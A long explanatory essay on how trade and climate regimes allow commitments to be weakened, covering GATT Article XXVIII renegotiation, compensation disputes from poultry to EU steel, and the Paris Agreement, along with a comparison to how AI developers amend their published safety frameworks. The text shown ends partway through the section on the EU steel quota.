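# Non-backsliding clauses and compensated renegotiation in trade and climate law, and their possible use for AI safety frameworks

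## Lawful ways to weaken a commitment

A non-backsliding clause forbids a party to weaken its commitments. Compensated renegotiation lets a party weaken a commitment if it offers something of similar value in exchange or accepts that others will withdraw commitments of their own. Trade treaties contain both, and under the Paris Agreement on climate change, countries are expected to make each new pledge stronger than the last. AI developers have also begun to publish safety commitments and to rewrite them, mostly on their own authority.

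### Five rules for changing a promise

A country might promise its trading partners never to charge an import duty of more than 10 percent on bicycles. Some years later, its own bicycle makers are losing sales and the government wants to charge 20 percent. Whether it may do so depends on the rule for amending the promise, and there are at least five possible rules.

Under free amendment, the government announces the new duty, so exporters know very little about next year's policy. Some trade arrangements work this way. For example, many rich countries charge lower duties on goods from developing countries under schemes such as the Generalized System of Preferences. The World Trade Organization (WTO), which administers the main global trade treaties, explains in its handbook on members' commitments that most of these preferences lie outside the contract between members, so the country granting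 them can revise or withdraw them on its own.

A rule of amendment with notice and reasons still lets the government change a commitment, but requires it to publish the change in advance and explain it. Importers then have time to adjust their orders, and critics can argue against the stated reasons. Nobody can stop the change or get compensation for it.

Amendment with compensation lets a government weaken a promise if it makes up its partners' loss. The government may raise its bicycle duty to 20 percent if, for example, it cuts its duty on some other product that its partners sell. If the two sides cannot agree, the partners may take back promises of about the same value. Article XXVIII of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), reproduced in the WTO's *Article XXVIII Modification of Schedules*, follows this pattern. Under it, the negotiators must try to keep the general level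 of promises "not less favourable to trade" than before.

A ratchet is a rule that lets a party strengthen a commitment but not weaken it. Under a ratchet, the government may cut the duty to 5 percent but may not raise it to 20. The GATT contains a small and unusual example. The Jones Act, an old US law, reserves domestic shipping routes for American-built ships with American crews, and the 1994 version of the GATT exempts it from rules it would otherwise break. The WTO's *General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade* allows the United States to amend the law without losing the exemption only if the amendment does not make the law less compatible with those rules. Trade specialists sometimes speak more loosely of the "ratchet effect" of an ordinary tariff promise. But the WTO handbook says that a country cannot reverse such a promise "at least not without compensation", so ordinary tariff promises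 fall under the compensation rule.

The strictest rule allows no change without everyone's consent. General treaty law starts close to this rule. Under the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, which sets the default rules for other treaties, the parties may amend a treaty by agreement, but an amendment to a treaty with many parties does not bind a party that does not join it. In the bicycle case, an exporting country that refused the new duty could still insist on 10 percent for its own bicycles, whatever the others had accepted.

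Real regimes mix these rules. Tariff promises form part of the WTO's founding treaty, and the WTO handbook concludes that changing any line of them requires the approval of all members, although some other amendments need only a two-thirds majority. Yet Article XXVIII leaves a country that has failed to reach agreement "free" to withdraw its promise. A procedure called certification reconciles the two. The WTO's secretariat circulates the proposed new text, any member may object, for example because it has not received the compensation it is due, and the Director-General certifies the text only when no objection remains. Roughly, the official wording changes only by consent, while the compensation rule governs what the country may do at its border.

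All five rules concern amendment, which changes the promise itself and binds the party to the new version. A breach leaves the promise unchanged and makes the party answerable for breaking it. A temporary escape clause suspends a promise without rewriting it, as with a WTO waiver, which must have a fixed end date. Leaving a treaty ends all of a party's future obligations under it, since the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* does not normally let a state withdraw from only part of a treaty.

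A government that cannot amend a promise will consider breaking it, seeking a waiver or withdrawing from the agreement, so a strict amendment rule does little to hold it to that promise if any of these alternatives is easy.

### Three settings

Twenty-three governments negotiated the GATT in 1947, and the WTO took over its administration in 1995. Each member has a schedule, a product-by-product list of its promises, and by 2007 the schedules filled some 27,000 pages. Each promise is called a concession. The usual concession on goods is a bound tariff, or binding, which is the maximum duty the country may charge on a product. The duty it actually charges, the applied rate, may be lower. A concession need not lower a duty. Hoda's *Tariff Negotiations and Renegotiations under the GATT and the WTO* points out that the GATT treats a promise not to raise a low duty as equal in value, in principle,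 to a cut in a high one. By making such a promise, a government gives up its own and its successors' freedom to raise the duty later.

A tariff concession often begins as a bargain between two countries, but under most-favoured-nation (MFN) treatment, a country that gives a trade advantage to one WTO member must give it to all. Any member can therefore bring a complaint if the importing country charges a higher tariff than it promised. The importing country can change the promise if it is willing to negotiate with the partners most affected and give something up in return.

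The Paris Agreement, which governments adopted in December 2015 under the UN climate convention (UNFCCC), relies instead on nationally determined contributions (NDCs), the climate pledges that each party sets for itself and renews every five years. No other country has to accept an NDC's content. The agreement obliges each party to "prepare, communicate and maintain" NDCs that it "intends to achieve", and to pursue domestic measures with that aim. A party must therefore have a pledge and work towards it, but is not bound to reach the target. It makes the pledge to all the other parties, and the agreement's secretariat enters it in a public registry. Between January 2024 and early November 2025, 113 parties submitted NDCs covering about 69 percent of 2019 emissions, according to Mongabay India's *As global emissions start to drop, UN warns acceleration on climate action* (2025). Each party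 can change its own NDC, though each new one is expected under the agreement to go beyond the last.

Leaving the Paris Agreement is fairly easy. A party can withdraw on one year's notice once the agreement has been in force for that party for three years. The United States' withdrawal took effect on January 27, 2026 (EconoTimes, *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31*, 2026). The UN Environment Programme later projected about 0.1°C more warming under existing pledges than it had a year earlier. It attributed the increase to the American withdrawal and revised estimates of past emissions (quoted in Borenstein, *UN projections say world is losing ground in fight to curb climate*, 2026).

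AI developers' promises are the newest and the least settled. A safety framework sets out how a developer will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models, such as help with making biological weapons. Holden Karnofsky worked on the idea in 2023 with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. He gives the basic form in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, in which a company declares that it is not safe to train a model with a given level of capability unless certain protections are in place. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the first framework in September 2023. In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments obtained voluntary commitments from sixteen companies at a summit in Seoul, as Computer Weekly reported in *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. Each company agreed to publish a framework and to name the thresholds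 at which it would consider a risk "intolerable". According to *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, by the law firm Freshfields, the companies also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Twelve companies had published frameworks by the time of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

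It is harder to say to whom these companies made their promise. Two governments asked for the Seoul commitments, and anyone can read the published frameworks, but no one made a matching promise, as a trading partner would. California's Senate Bill 53 also legally requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it.

Each company can change its own framework, and METR found provisions for updating in all twelve. OpenAI calls its framework a "living document". Version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework required board approval for changes, publication before they took effect and a log of the differences, which is close to amendment with notice. Anthropic has since replaced it with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) and had reached version 3.4 by July 2026. Magic, which builds coding models, explicitly allows its policy to be loosened. Its board, with input from outside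 advisers, may raise the policy's capability threshold if public evidence emerges that more capable models can spread freely without significant catastrophic risk.

### Four questions to put to each case

Two regimes with the same written amendment rule can work very differently. Most of the difference comes from what the baseline is, who judges whether a change is a weakening, to whom the party making the change owes something, and what happens if it gives nothing.

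The baseline is the earlier commitment or level of protection against which one judges whether a change is stronger or weaker, and even tariffs have more than one possible baseline. In the trade round that ended in 1994, Brazil promised to charge no more than 35 percent on retreaded tyres and the rubber strips for retreading them. According to the WTO handbook, it was charging 14 and 16 percent in 2006. An increase to 30 percent would have hurt exporters badly, but it would not have been a weakening when measured against the promised maximum, called the bound tariff. The gap between actual and bound tariffs can be far wider, as in Kenya, where a 1999 WTO study put the average duty on farm products at 16.7 percent and the average bound tariff at 100 percent. The GATT itself uses different baselines for different purposes. When several countries form a customs union with a common tariff, the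 test of whether they have raised barriers overall compares the new duties with those they actually charged before, according to the WTO booklet on the agreement. Duties are at least numbers, but if an AI developer swaps one description of a dangerous capability for another, a reader has to decide what the old description covered before comparing the two.

A WTO member does not have the final say on what its own schedule means, because other members can take a disagreement to the organisation's dispute settlement system. The Paris Agreement has a committee of experts to promote compliance, but the agreement requires it to work in a "non-adversarial and non-punitive" way, so it is very different from a court. AI frameworks generally leave such judgements to the company's own board or executives, sometimes with outside advice.

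Many more parties can benefit from a promise than can claim compensation when it is weakened. All WTO members enjoy a bound tariff because of MFN treatment, yet the right to compensation belongs largely to the country that first negotiated it and to the main suppliers of the product. The gap is wider for climate pledges and AI frameworks. A weaker climate pledge harms people nearly everywhere, each of them a little, but Article 4 of the Paris Agreement, which governs NDCs, gives no party a claim to compensation. Likewise, when a company loosens its safety framework, no one has an obvious claim. A regulator or a fund could perhaps stand in for the public, but somebody would first have to put a value on the loss.

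The answer to the last question, about what happens when a party doesn't compensate the others, determines whether compensation is required or only requested. A company that weakens a voluntary framework may lose the trust of customers and staff, and a country that weakens its NDC may face criticism from other governments, but neither owes anyone compensation. In trade, if a country withdraws a concession and offers too little in return, its partners may withdraw substantially equivalent concessions, meaning promises worth about as much as what they lost. The WTO handbook attributes the durability of tariff promises to this threat, which comes from abroad and so remains when the government at home changes.

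## How GATT Article XXVIII lets a country withdraw a tariff promise

The negotiators who wrote the GATT in 1947 guaranteed the tariff promises in the first schedules for only about three years, until January 1951, after which a country could renegotiate any item. Records collected by the WTO show that they wanted governments to be able to take back individual promises "as an alternative to complete withdrawal from the Agreement".

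Governments extended the guarantee three times, eventually to 1958. In the meantime, they let individual countries reopen particular promises under a practice called "sympathetic consideration". They rewrote Article XXVIII in 1954–55, and the new text, in force since October 1957, still applies. Under it, the schedules renew automatically every three years, and countries can reopen them in several ways.

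### Three ways to reopen a promise

The government that promised to charge no more than 10 percent on bicycles and now wants to charge 20 can wait for the open season, which comes every three years. Changes take legal effect on the first day of a three-year period. The first period began on 1 January 1958, so the next begins on 1 January 2027. The government must give notice three to six months ahead, between July and September, and finish its talks by the end of December. In the GATT years, other members routinely gave more time to governments that missed the deadline.

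A government that cannot wait may cite special circumstances and ask the other members for permission to negotiate immediately. They have 30 days to decide, and talks on one or a few products should then take about 60 days. Members have avoided defining special circumstances too closely. One argument in a 1973 debate was that a rigorous definition would only encourage countries to use the looser procedure of reserving their rights in advance.

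Permission soon became a formality. Anwarul Hoda, in *Tariff Negotiations and Renegotiations under the GATT and the WTO*, found that by 1958 the responsible committee no longer examined the circumstances in detail, and approved some requests even though the documents had circulated late. In April 1960 Australia asked for permission when the next open season was only months away. It had just relaxed its import licensing, leaving about 90 percent of its imports exempt, and the government wanted to show critics at home that the GATT still left it room to protect an industry. The talks that followed lasted until July 1961.

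The most flexible route is for a government to notify other members, before a three-year period begins, that it reserves the right to modify its schedule at any time during that period. It then needs no permission to renegotiate and has no deadline for starting or finishing talks. The reservation must cover the whole schedule, not just a few sensitive products.

When a country makes a reservation, other members may reopen the concessions they initially negotiated with it during the same three years. They must follow the same procedure and face the same demands for compensation, but the reserving country's exporters can no longer count on those concessions staying in place for the full period.

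Two other GATT rules lead to much the same negotiations. One lets a developing country reopen a concession at any time to help establish a particular industry. The other applies when countries form a customs union and its common tariff is higher than one of them had promised.

### Who takes part

The government sends the WTO secretariat a list of the products whose tariff commitments it wants to reopen, with three years of import statistics by country of origin. The secretariat circulates the list as a secret document. The official notes to Article XXVIII call for "the greatest possible secrecy", because importers who learned of a coming increase could rush goods in ahead of it. The government should also tell its main partners what compensation it would offer. Most of these steps come from non-binding guidelines that members adopted in 1980 and, according to Hoda, have followed "less than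 fully".

The government must negotiate with any country that holds initial negotiating rights, which normally means the country that first bargained for the concession. Suppose Japan obtained the 10 percent ceiling on bicycles decades ago by cutting one of its own duties. Japan still holds these rights even if it no longer sells many bicycles there. If later trade rounds lowered the ceiling, other countries may hold rights too, each at a different rate.

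In the Kennedy Round of the 1960s, governments began to cut tariffs by a general formula instead of product by product, so no particular country had bargained for most of the cuts. Members therefore agreed that the rights to these cuts would "float" to whichever country is a principal supplier of the product when a member wants to reopen the concession.

The government must also negotiate with the principal supplier, a category that members added when they rewrote the article. A country qualifies if it has had a larger share of the market than the holder of initial negotiating rights, as Vietnam would if it now outsold Japan. The drafters wanted to include the exporter with the most trade at stake, but they also worried that too many participants would make agreement too difficult. The notes therefore allow one principal supplier of this kind, or two if their shares are nearly equal.

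Using market share favours large exporters, but members have made two exceptions for countries that sell less but depend more on the product. First, a country can qualify if the concession affects a major part of its total exports. Argentina obtained this status in 1992 for the soya it sold to the European Economic Community (EEC), the forerunner of the EU. Second, the WTO's *Understanding on the Interpretation of Article XXVIII*, which members agreed in 1994, gives the same standing to the member that gets the largest share of its total exports from selling the product to that market.

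Countries with a substantial interest have a weaker position, because the government only has to consult them. The notes define a substantial interest only as a significant share of the market, and call the term "not capable of a precise definition". In practice, members have put the line at about 10 percent of imports, so a country with 4 percent of the bicycle market will normally have no say when the tariff rises. Members generally count only trade at MFN rates, so a country that exports its bicycles under a special preference may not qualify, however many it sells.

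Exporters have 90 days to claim an interest. If the government accepts a claim, the claim is settled. If it refuses, the exporter can take the claim to the membership. The drafters of 1947 foresaw that a country might claim a remote interest just to delay a change, and they wanted a majority to be able to overrule such a claim.

### What counts as enough compensation

The government must try to keep the overall balance of concessions "not less favourable to trade", but it does not have to succeed or preserve the balance for each product. If it compensates with a lower tariff on cameras, for example, Vietnam, as the principal supplier of bicycles, normally receives initial negotiating rights in that concession. The government cannot then withdraw the concession without negotiating with Vietnam again.

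Article XXVIII contains no general formula for valuing a concession. In 1988 the GATT's legal adviser told member governments that negotiators usually looked at imports over the previous three years and whether they were rising or falling. Negotiators then considered the size of the tariff increase and estimated how strongly buyers would react to a higher price. Members had twice concluded that they could not write firm rules for this, and they left negotiators to settle the figure case by case.

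Under the notes, the government should not have to provide compensation, or face retaliation, greater than the withdrawal it seeks, judged by trade conditions at the time. This limit protects it when several countries have claims on the same product.

In some settlements, the government raising a duty has cut other tariffs and also let the affected country withdraw a concession of its own. In one case that Hoda describes, the compensation covered more trade than the withdrawal, and the parties agreed that the country giving the compensation could use the surplus as credit towards a later withdrawal.

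A concession can also gain value after a country makes it, and the country may not have to compensate its trading partners for that gain when it renegotiates. The EEC had promised a duty-free quota of 1.5 million tonnes of newsprint a year. In 1984, newsprint from several neighbouring countries became duty-free under separate free-trade agreements, so those countries no longer needed the quota, which left more of it for Canada. The EEC responded by opening a quota of only 500,000 tonnes for the remaining suppliers. A GATT panel found that the EEC had broken its promise by acting alone, but that it could negotiate some reduction in the quota without compensation because its own free-trade agreements had created the extra value.

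### Replacing an open promise with a quota

The 1994 understanding contains a formula for cases where a government replaces an unlimited tariff concession with a tariff-rate quota. An unlimited concession, the normal kind, caps the duty however much the country imports, whereas a tariff-rate quota lets in only a set quantity at the low duty. The switch takes away exporters' chance to grow, even though it may look like a small change, particularly when the quota is close to current imports.

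Paragraph 6 of the understanding therefore bases compensation on future trade. Negotiators estimate what imports would have been without the quota and subtract the quota from the estimate. They calculate the estimate in two ways and use the higher result:

- Method (a) takes average annual imports over the last three representative years and adds either the average annual growth rate or 10 percent, whichever is greater.
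- Method (b) takes imports in the most recent year and adds 10 percent.

Suppose imports were 90, 100 and 110 units in the last three years and the new quota is 60 units. Imports grew by 11.1 percent and then by 10 percent, an average of about 10.6 percent. Method (a) adds this growth rate to the three-year average of 100, which gives about 110.6 units. Method (b) adds 10 percent to the latest year's 110, which gives 121 units. Compensation is based on the higher figure minus the quota, or 61 units, although the quota is only 50 units below current imports.

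In this example, method (b) decides the outcome because trade is growing. Method (a) matters when trade has been shrinking, as the second column shows.

| | Imports of 90, 100, 110 | Imports of 110, 100, 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Method (a) | 110.6 | 110 |
| Method (b) | 121 | 99 |
| Basis for compensation with a quota of 60 | 61 | 50 |
| Cut in current trade | 50 | 30 |

In both columns the basis is larger than the immediate cut, as the understanding is meant to ensure. The formula also counts all imports above the quota as lost, even though some may still come in at the higher duty.

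These figures are quantities of trade. The government would offer lower duties on other products rather than pay money, and the negotiators would still have to agree on how much those lower duties were worth.

Compensation may not exceed what the government would owe for withdrawing the concession completely. This cap is most likely to matter when the quota is very small. With a quota of 10 units and rising imports, for example, the formula gives 111 units. If the negotiators valued complete withdrawal at the latest year's imports, 110 units, the cap would reduce compensation to 110.

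### When the talks fail

Neither Japan nor Vietnam can veto the increase on bicycles. Hoda calls the government's right to go ahead without agreement "absolute", if it follows the procedure. The drafters stated explicitly that it must negotiate before it acts.

If talks fail, a government that used the special-circumstances route must also refer the matter to the membership before going ahead. It may not go ahead if the members find that it has "unreasonably failed to offer adequate compensation". Under the old GATT, only the EEC took this step, when it referred its talks on oilseeds to the other members in 1992. They could not agree on an answer, and the EEC then reached a compromise with the United States.

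Once the government has acted, holders of initial negotiating rights, principal suppliers and countries with a substantial interest may all withdraw substantially equivalent concessions. They have six months to do so and must give 30 days' written notice, but they don't need anyone's permission. A country with a substantial interest has this right even if the others have settled, so a government that consults it without reaching an agreement risks such a withdrawal. Each country may withdraw only concessions that it initially negotiated with the government that raised the duty.

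The parties can extend the six-month deadline. The EU reopened all its tariff-rate quotas in 2018 because the United Kingdom was leaving, and 27 WTO members claimed an interest. It had not reached agreement with all of them when the British transition period ended, but it changed the quotas on 1 January 2021. It has since kept negotiating and has repeatedly extended the deadline, most recently to July 2025, according to the WTO's *Factual Report on the Status of Renegotiations under Article XXVIII* (2026). The extensions let its partners keep negotiating without losing their right to respond.

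In 1947, one of the drafters called such a response "a negotiation in reverse". In an ordinary negotiation, Japan lowers a duty on something the other country sells and obtains the 10 percent ceiling on bicycles in exchange. If the other country takes back its ceiling, Japan may take back what it gave, which returns both roughly to where they started. The drafters meant the right to restore the balance and did not want countries to use it "in a punitive way". A government that withdraws a concession under Article XXVIII has followed the rules, so there is no violation to punish.

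The drafters contrasted this with the GATT's complaints procedure in Article XXIII, under which members can authorise an injured country to suspend concessions towards one other country alone. An early draft of Article XXVIII could have had the same effect, since it allowed affected countries to suspend concessions on the trade of the country that had acted. When asked whether they meant to permit discrimination, the drafters agreed that they did not and changed "suspend" to "withdraw".

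As a result, a country must respond on an MFN basis. Suppose Vietnam responds to the bicycle tariff increase by raising its bound tariff on cheese, which the other country exports. The higher duty also applies to cheese from New Zealand, which was not involved in the bicycle increase. If New Zealand has negotiating rights on cheese, Vietnam may now owe it compensation. In 1990, an arbitrator in a wheat dispute between Canada and the EEC noted that Canada would have to compensate third countries if it withdrew concessions. The drafters had recognized the problem in 1947 and left members to resolve it if it arose.

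The drafters were also vague about what makes two concessions substantially equivalent. The chairman of the drafting group said it would depend on what the affected country had originally given in return for the lost concession. This fits the idea of a negotiation in reverse, but it is hard to apply decades later, when trade has changed and nobody remembers what was exchanged. Later practice was based on current trade instead, and in 1978 a panel on zinc duties tied the response to the damage the exporter had actually suffered.

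Countries have seldom used the right to withdraw tariff promises of their own in response. Hoda found only three such withdrawals between 1958 and 1994, leaving aside customs unions. He says this was mainly because most talks succeeded, but also because countries wanted to avoid a chain of withdrawals and the MFN requirement made the right awkward to use. A GATT secretariat note from 1983 adds that countries that have made few tariff promises may have nothing suitable to withdraw. The small number of withdrawals is therefore weak evidence that exporters were content with what they got, since some may have accepted a poor offer because they had no good way to respond.

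### How often countries have used it

According to the WTO, governments had made 275 requests to renegotiate under the old GATT by 1 January 1995. They made 78 in the open season, 64 under special circumstances or the earlier practice of sympathetic consideration, and 133 under reserved rights. A request could cover anything from one product to an entire schedule. South Africa, Australia and New Zealand made 105 of the 275.

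Countries came to prefer reserved rights over the other two routes. Hoda counted 27 requests made in the open season during the 1960s, 21 under special circumstances and 11 under reserved rights. In the 1980s, 54 requests used reserved rights and only 2 used each of the other routes. Reserved rights had become so convenient that countries also used them for temporary tariff increases, instead of the GATT's emergency clause for sudden surges of imports.

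The number of reservations rose from 4 in 1958–60 to 37 in 1994–96. Many governments made them as a precaution, with no particular product in mind. The 1983 secretariat note recorded a worry that these reservations made bound tariffs less secure, since a country that had reserved its rights could reopen any promise at any time during the period the reservation covered.

As reservations spread, making one probably became less risky. The risk is that a country's partners may reopen the concessions they negotiated with it. But a partner that has made its own reservation can already reopen its whole schedule, so it gains no new right. Once a country's main partners have all reserved their rights, it has little reason not to do the same.

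The WTO secretariat listed 58 renegotiations from 1995 to February 2026, or about two a year, compared with about six a year under the old GATT. The gap between bound and actual duties may partly explain the decline, since it lets a country like Kenya raise most of its farm duties far above their current levels without renegotiating.

Of the 58 cases, 42 relied on reserved rights and 4 on the open season. Only 3 were requests to negotiate under special circumstances. Gabon obtained permission in 2013, Grenada withdrew its request and used the open season instead, and Trinidad and Tobago failed to get approval in 2018 for a single tariff line on cement. The other 9 arose mainly from customs unions and from changes in how countries classify goods.

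The cases vary widely in size. The EU renegotiated one tariff line for garlic, while Armenia's case covers 7,036 lines. Large requests can attract a lot of opposition. When Ukraine asked in 2012 to reopen 371 lines, 30 members claimed an interest, and Ukraine withdrew the request two years later.

Nine of the cases began in 2023 or later. West African countries started eight of them in 2023, and the EU started the ninth, on steel, in 2025. In May 2026 China told other WTO members that countries were increasingly using Article XXVIII, and counted 29 renegotiations as concluded and 18 as under way, according to Freight News' *Members address current trade tensions transparency at Goods Council meeting* (2026). *China to highlight proper use of tariff schedule modifications at WTO* (Kanth, 2026) reports that the United Kingdom had also opened consultations by then.

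## What withdrawal has cost, from poultry in 1963 to EU steel in 2026

Article XXVIII leaves the value of a withdrawn concession to negotiation. Negotiators who could not agree have sometimes asked a panel for help. The panels had to decide which years of trade to count and how much an exporter would have sold under different conditions.

### Poultry and the light-truck duty

When the founding members of the EEC replaced their national tariffs with a common one, they withdrew West Germany's tariff promise on poultry. A new import levy, introduced in 1962 under the common farm policy, then cut American sales sharply. The two sides could not agree on how much trade the United States had lost, so in 1963 they asked a GATT panel for an advisory opinion.

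According to WTO records, the panel valued American poultry exports to West Germany as of 1 September 1960. It started from the latest year of data that negotiators could have had by then, July 1959 to June 1960. But West Germany restricted imports that year with discriminatory quotas, so actual sales understated the concession's value. The panel therefore estimated what American exporters could reasonably have expected to sell without the quotas.

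American exporters would have had a larger share of the existing market. Germans would also have eaten more poultry, because American poultry was cheaper. The panel did not credit the United States with all of this extra consumption, because other exporters would have adjusted their prices to keep their customers and some European countries were expanding production. It divided up the increase using Switzerland as a guide, because the market there was "free and competitive". If American exporters had supplied half of Switzerland's imports, for example, the panel would have credited them with about half of the extra German demand. Its final figure was $26 million.

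The estimate relied on German buyers behaving roughly like Swiss ones. The panel also used only information available in September 1960, so it did not count any later growth in American sales.

The United States sized its response to match the $26 million. In December 1963 President Johnson withdrew concessions on brandy, potato starch, dextrin (a starch product used in glues) and light trucks. The truck duty rose from 8.5 to 25 percent in January 1964. The increases had to apply to all GATT members, so the government chose products that came largely from the EEC, such as Volkswagen's vans and pickups. The poultry dispute therefore cost truck makers and distillers money, as well as the Americans who bought their products.

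The United States later reversed the other three increases, but the 25 percent truck duty was still in place in 2025. It also applied to Japanese trucks, which few Americans bought in 1964. A withdrawal under Article XXVIII has no end date, and the United States did not have to review this one as trade changed. The $26 million figure therefore limited the initial response but is a poor measure of what the truck duty has cost since.

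A later farm dispute ended differently, with compensation, because the two sides kept negotiating. When Spain joined the EEC in 1986, variable levies replaced the tariff limits it had promised on maize and sorghum. The United States suspended concessions, then restored them under a 1987 agreement that gave it compensation until the end of 1990. As that date approached, it announced new suspensions. The EEC argued that the agreement had settled the matter, but it extended the compensation, eventually until December 1993.

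### Zinc and newsprint

Hoda counted three withdrawals outside customs unions, one of which was Canada's response to a higher zinc duty in 1976. The EEC had been charging a fixed sum per tonne on lead and zinc and wanted to charge a percentage of the price instead. The percentage equivalent of a fixed duty changes with the price. For example, a duty of $26 a tonne is 2.6 percent when zinc costs $1,000 a tonne, but 1.3 percent when it costs $2,000. The new rate therefore depended on which years' prices the negotiators used.

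The EEC chose 3.5 percent for both metals. Australia agreed, but Canada did not accept the zinc rate. After the EEC introduced the rate in January 1976, Canada withdrew concessions covering as much trade as all its zinc exports to the EEC, averaged over 1973–75.

In 1978 a panel found that the EEC should have used prices from 1972–74, the latest three years for which it could have obtained figures during the talks. Over those years, the old duty averaged 2.64 percent of the value of all the EEC's zinc imports. The EEC should have set the new rate at that figure or the nearest half-point. Instead, it raised the duty without compensating for the increase, so Canada was entitled to respond.

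But Canada had responded as if the EEC had withdrawn the zinc concession completely, when the EEC still promised to charge no more than 3.5 percent. On $100 million of zinc, an increase from 2.64 to 3.5 percent adds about $860,000 a year in duty. Canada's method would have removed its own tariff ceilings on $100 million of imports. The panel concluded that Canada should have based its response on the increase in duty on Canadian zinc. Canada should also have taken into account that the new lead duty was lower than the one its exporters had been paying.

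The panel did not calculate how much Canada could withdraw in retaliation, because it considered the value of a tariff promise too complex to assess. It did say that Canada should restore its concessions once the EEC lowered the zinc duty or offered something of equal value.

In the 1984 newsprint case, the panel let the EEC seek a smaller duty-free quota without compensation because the EEC's free-trade agreements had made the quota more valuable to Canada. Exporters had been filling the entire quota of 1.5 million tonnes, but Canada had never supplied more than half. The panel took this as evidence that European Free Trade Association (EFTA) countries had been using part of the rest, which they no longer needed.

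Canada had made no concession in return for this gain. If the EEC had owed compensation for it, a government that removed duties on one group's exports could owe other exporters more when it later changed its quota. This reasoning would not obviously apply if a concession became more valuable because consumers wanted more newsprint, because a tariff promise is supposed to let exporters share in that kind of market growth.

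The panel recommended keeping the quota at 1.5 million tonnes until the talks ended, but it did not say how far the quota could fall. Canada's sales may have reached 750,000 tonnes in some years, so the 500,000-tonne quota that the EEC had opened unilaterally for 1984 might have cut existing trade as well as the unexpected gain.

The EEC suggested, as an alternative, keeping the quota at 1.5 million tonnes but counting EFTA's newsprint against it. The panel found no rule against this, but rejected it because goods that already enter duty-free cannot use up a duty-free quota. Counting EFTA's newsprint would have removed much of the promised quota's value, even though its size stayed the same.

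### Withdrawing a promise on services

The General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS), in force since 1995, has its own procedure for withdrawing commitments. Under Article XXI, a member may withdraw a commitment that has been in force for at least three years if it gives at least three months' notice. Any member whose benefits may be affected can ask for negotiations, so a small exporter does not need to show a significant market share.

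The main difference from goods is what happens when the talks fail. An affected member can ask for arbitration, and the withdrawing member then may not act until it has provided any compensation the arbitrators find it owes. If it acts anyway, members that took part in the arbitration may withdraw substantially equivalent benefits from it alone, whereas under Article XXVIII they would have to raise barriers against other countries too. If nobody asks for arbitration, the member is free to withdraw its commitment.

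The United States used Article XXI in 2007, after losing a dispute with Antigua and Barbuda, a small Caribbean country whose companies offered online gambling to Americans. The American services schedule included "other recreational services (except sporting)". The United States said it had never meant to promise access to its gambling market, but WTO adjudicators found that the words covered gambling. In May, the government announced that it would withdraw the commitment rather than change its laws.

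Several other members, including the EU, Japan, Canada and Australia, also claimed compensation. The United States settled with these four by promising to keep its markets open in warehousing, technical testing, private research and development, and some postal services. It had already opened these markets, so the promise secured foreign companies' existing access but gave them no new access. By 2013 every claimant except Antigua had accepted compensation.

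In the original dispute, arbitrators had separately calculated how much Antigua was losing because the United States had not complied. Antigua claimed $3.44 billion a year and the United States about $500,000. The gap came largely from different assumptions about what compliance would require. Antigua's loss was much larger if the United States had to open its whole online gambling market than if it could comply by opening only remote betting on horse races. The arbitrators used the narrower assumption and set the loss at $21 million a year.

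That figure applied to the continuing breach of the commitment, and no arbitrators ever ruled on the compensation due for withdrawing it. The case therefore shows little about how well arbitration under Article XXI would work. The arbitrators in the original dispute did allow Antigua to suspend protection for American intellectual property, because raising barriers to American imports would have done more harm to Antigua itself. WTO members gave final authorisation in 2013, but Antigua did not use it in the following decade.

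### The EU's steel quota

In the trade round that ended in 1994, the EU agreed to phase out its duties on most steel products and bound them at zero, with no limit on quantity. In 2018 it restricted steel imports under a safeguard, which WTO rules allow for up to eight years to counter a harmful increase in imports. Steel within the safeguard quotas remained duty-free, and the EU charged a 25 percent duty on anything above them.

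The safeguard expired on 30 June 2026, and a tariff-rate quota replaced it the next day. Importers can now bring in 18,345,922 tonnes of steel a year duty-free and must pay a 50 percent duty on anything more, up from 25 percent under the safeguard. Any anti-dumping duties are extra. The regulation has no expiry date, but the European Commission must evaluate it by June 2029 and every three years after that.

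The regulation's number is 2026/1384 in the European Union's official text. The European Commission's *Protecting EU steelmaking* gives it as 2026/1284, apparently by mistake. It also gives the number of steel categories as 30, while the Commission's *Questions and Answers on Implementing the EU’s Steel Regulation* gives it as 26. The regulation has 26 numbered categories but splits four of them in two, which makes 30 separate quotas.

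The Commission says the new quotas are on average 47 percent lower than the safeguard quotas, and EUbusiness gives the comparison year as 2024. Lee (2026), in *Korea secures 2.07 mil. ton dedicated EU steel quota under new TRQ*, gives the previous total as 33.82 million tonnes, which makes the reduction about 46 percent.

The EU set the new total with an older baseline. As the European Union's *Addressing the negative trade-related effects of global overcapacity* (2026) explains, officials took the share of the EU market that imports held in 2013, about 13 percent, and applied it to steel consumption in 2024. They chose 2013 because they considered it the last year before worldwide overcapacity began to affect the market. The size of the loss depends on which of three baselines one uses:

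| Baseline | Duty-free access | Reduction under the new quota |
|---|---|---|
| The EU's zero-duty promise | No limit | Everything above 18.35 million tonnes |
| The previous year's safeguard quotas | 33.82 million tonnes | 15.47 million tonnes |
| The 2013 market share applied to 2024 consumption | 18.35 million tonnes | None |

The baseline under Article XXVIII is the zero-duty promise. The 47 percent figure comes from comparing the new quota with a temporary restriction that was about to end. Without the new measure, exporters would have regained unlimited duty-free access on 1 July, except where other trade measures applied.

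The usual method of valuing a concession and the quota formula both use recent imports, so sales that exporters have gained since 2013 should count as a loss when the EU takes them away. The EU cites overcapacity as its reason for wanting fewer imports, but Article XXVIII does not reduce the compensation due when a member has a good reason for withdrawing a concession.

The safeguard could complicate the calculation because, if it held imports down, recent trade would understate what exporters could have sold, as it did for American poultry under German quotas. The notes to Article XXVIII provide for adjusting for such restrictions only if they are discriminatory, and the EU could argue that a safeguard quota was not.

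### What the exporting countries received

The Commission says that since proposing the measure in October 2025 it has negotiated with more than twenty partners, most of which have free-trade agreements with the EU. It has reserved about 9.15 million tonnes, half the total quota, for countries with such agreements. All exporters, including those with access to the reserved half, may compete for the rest.

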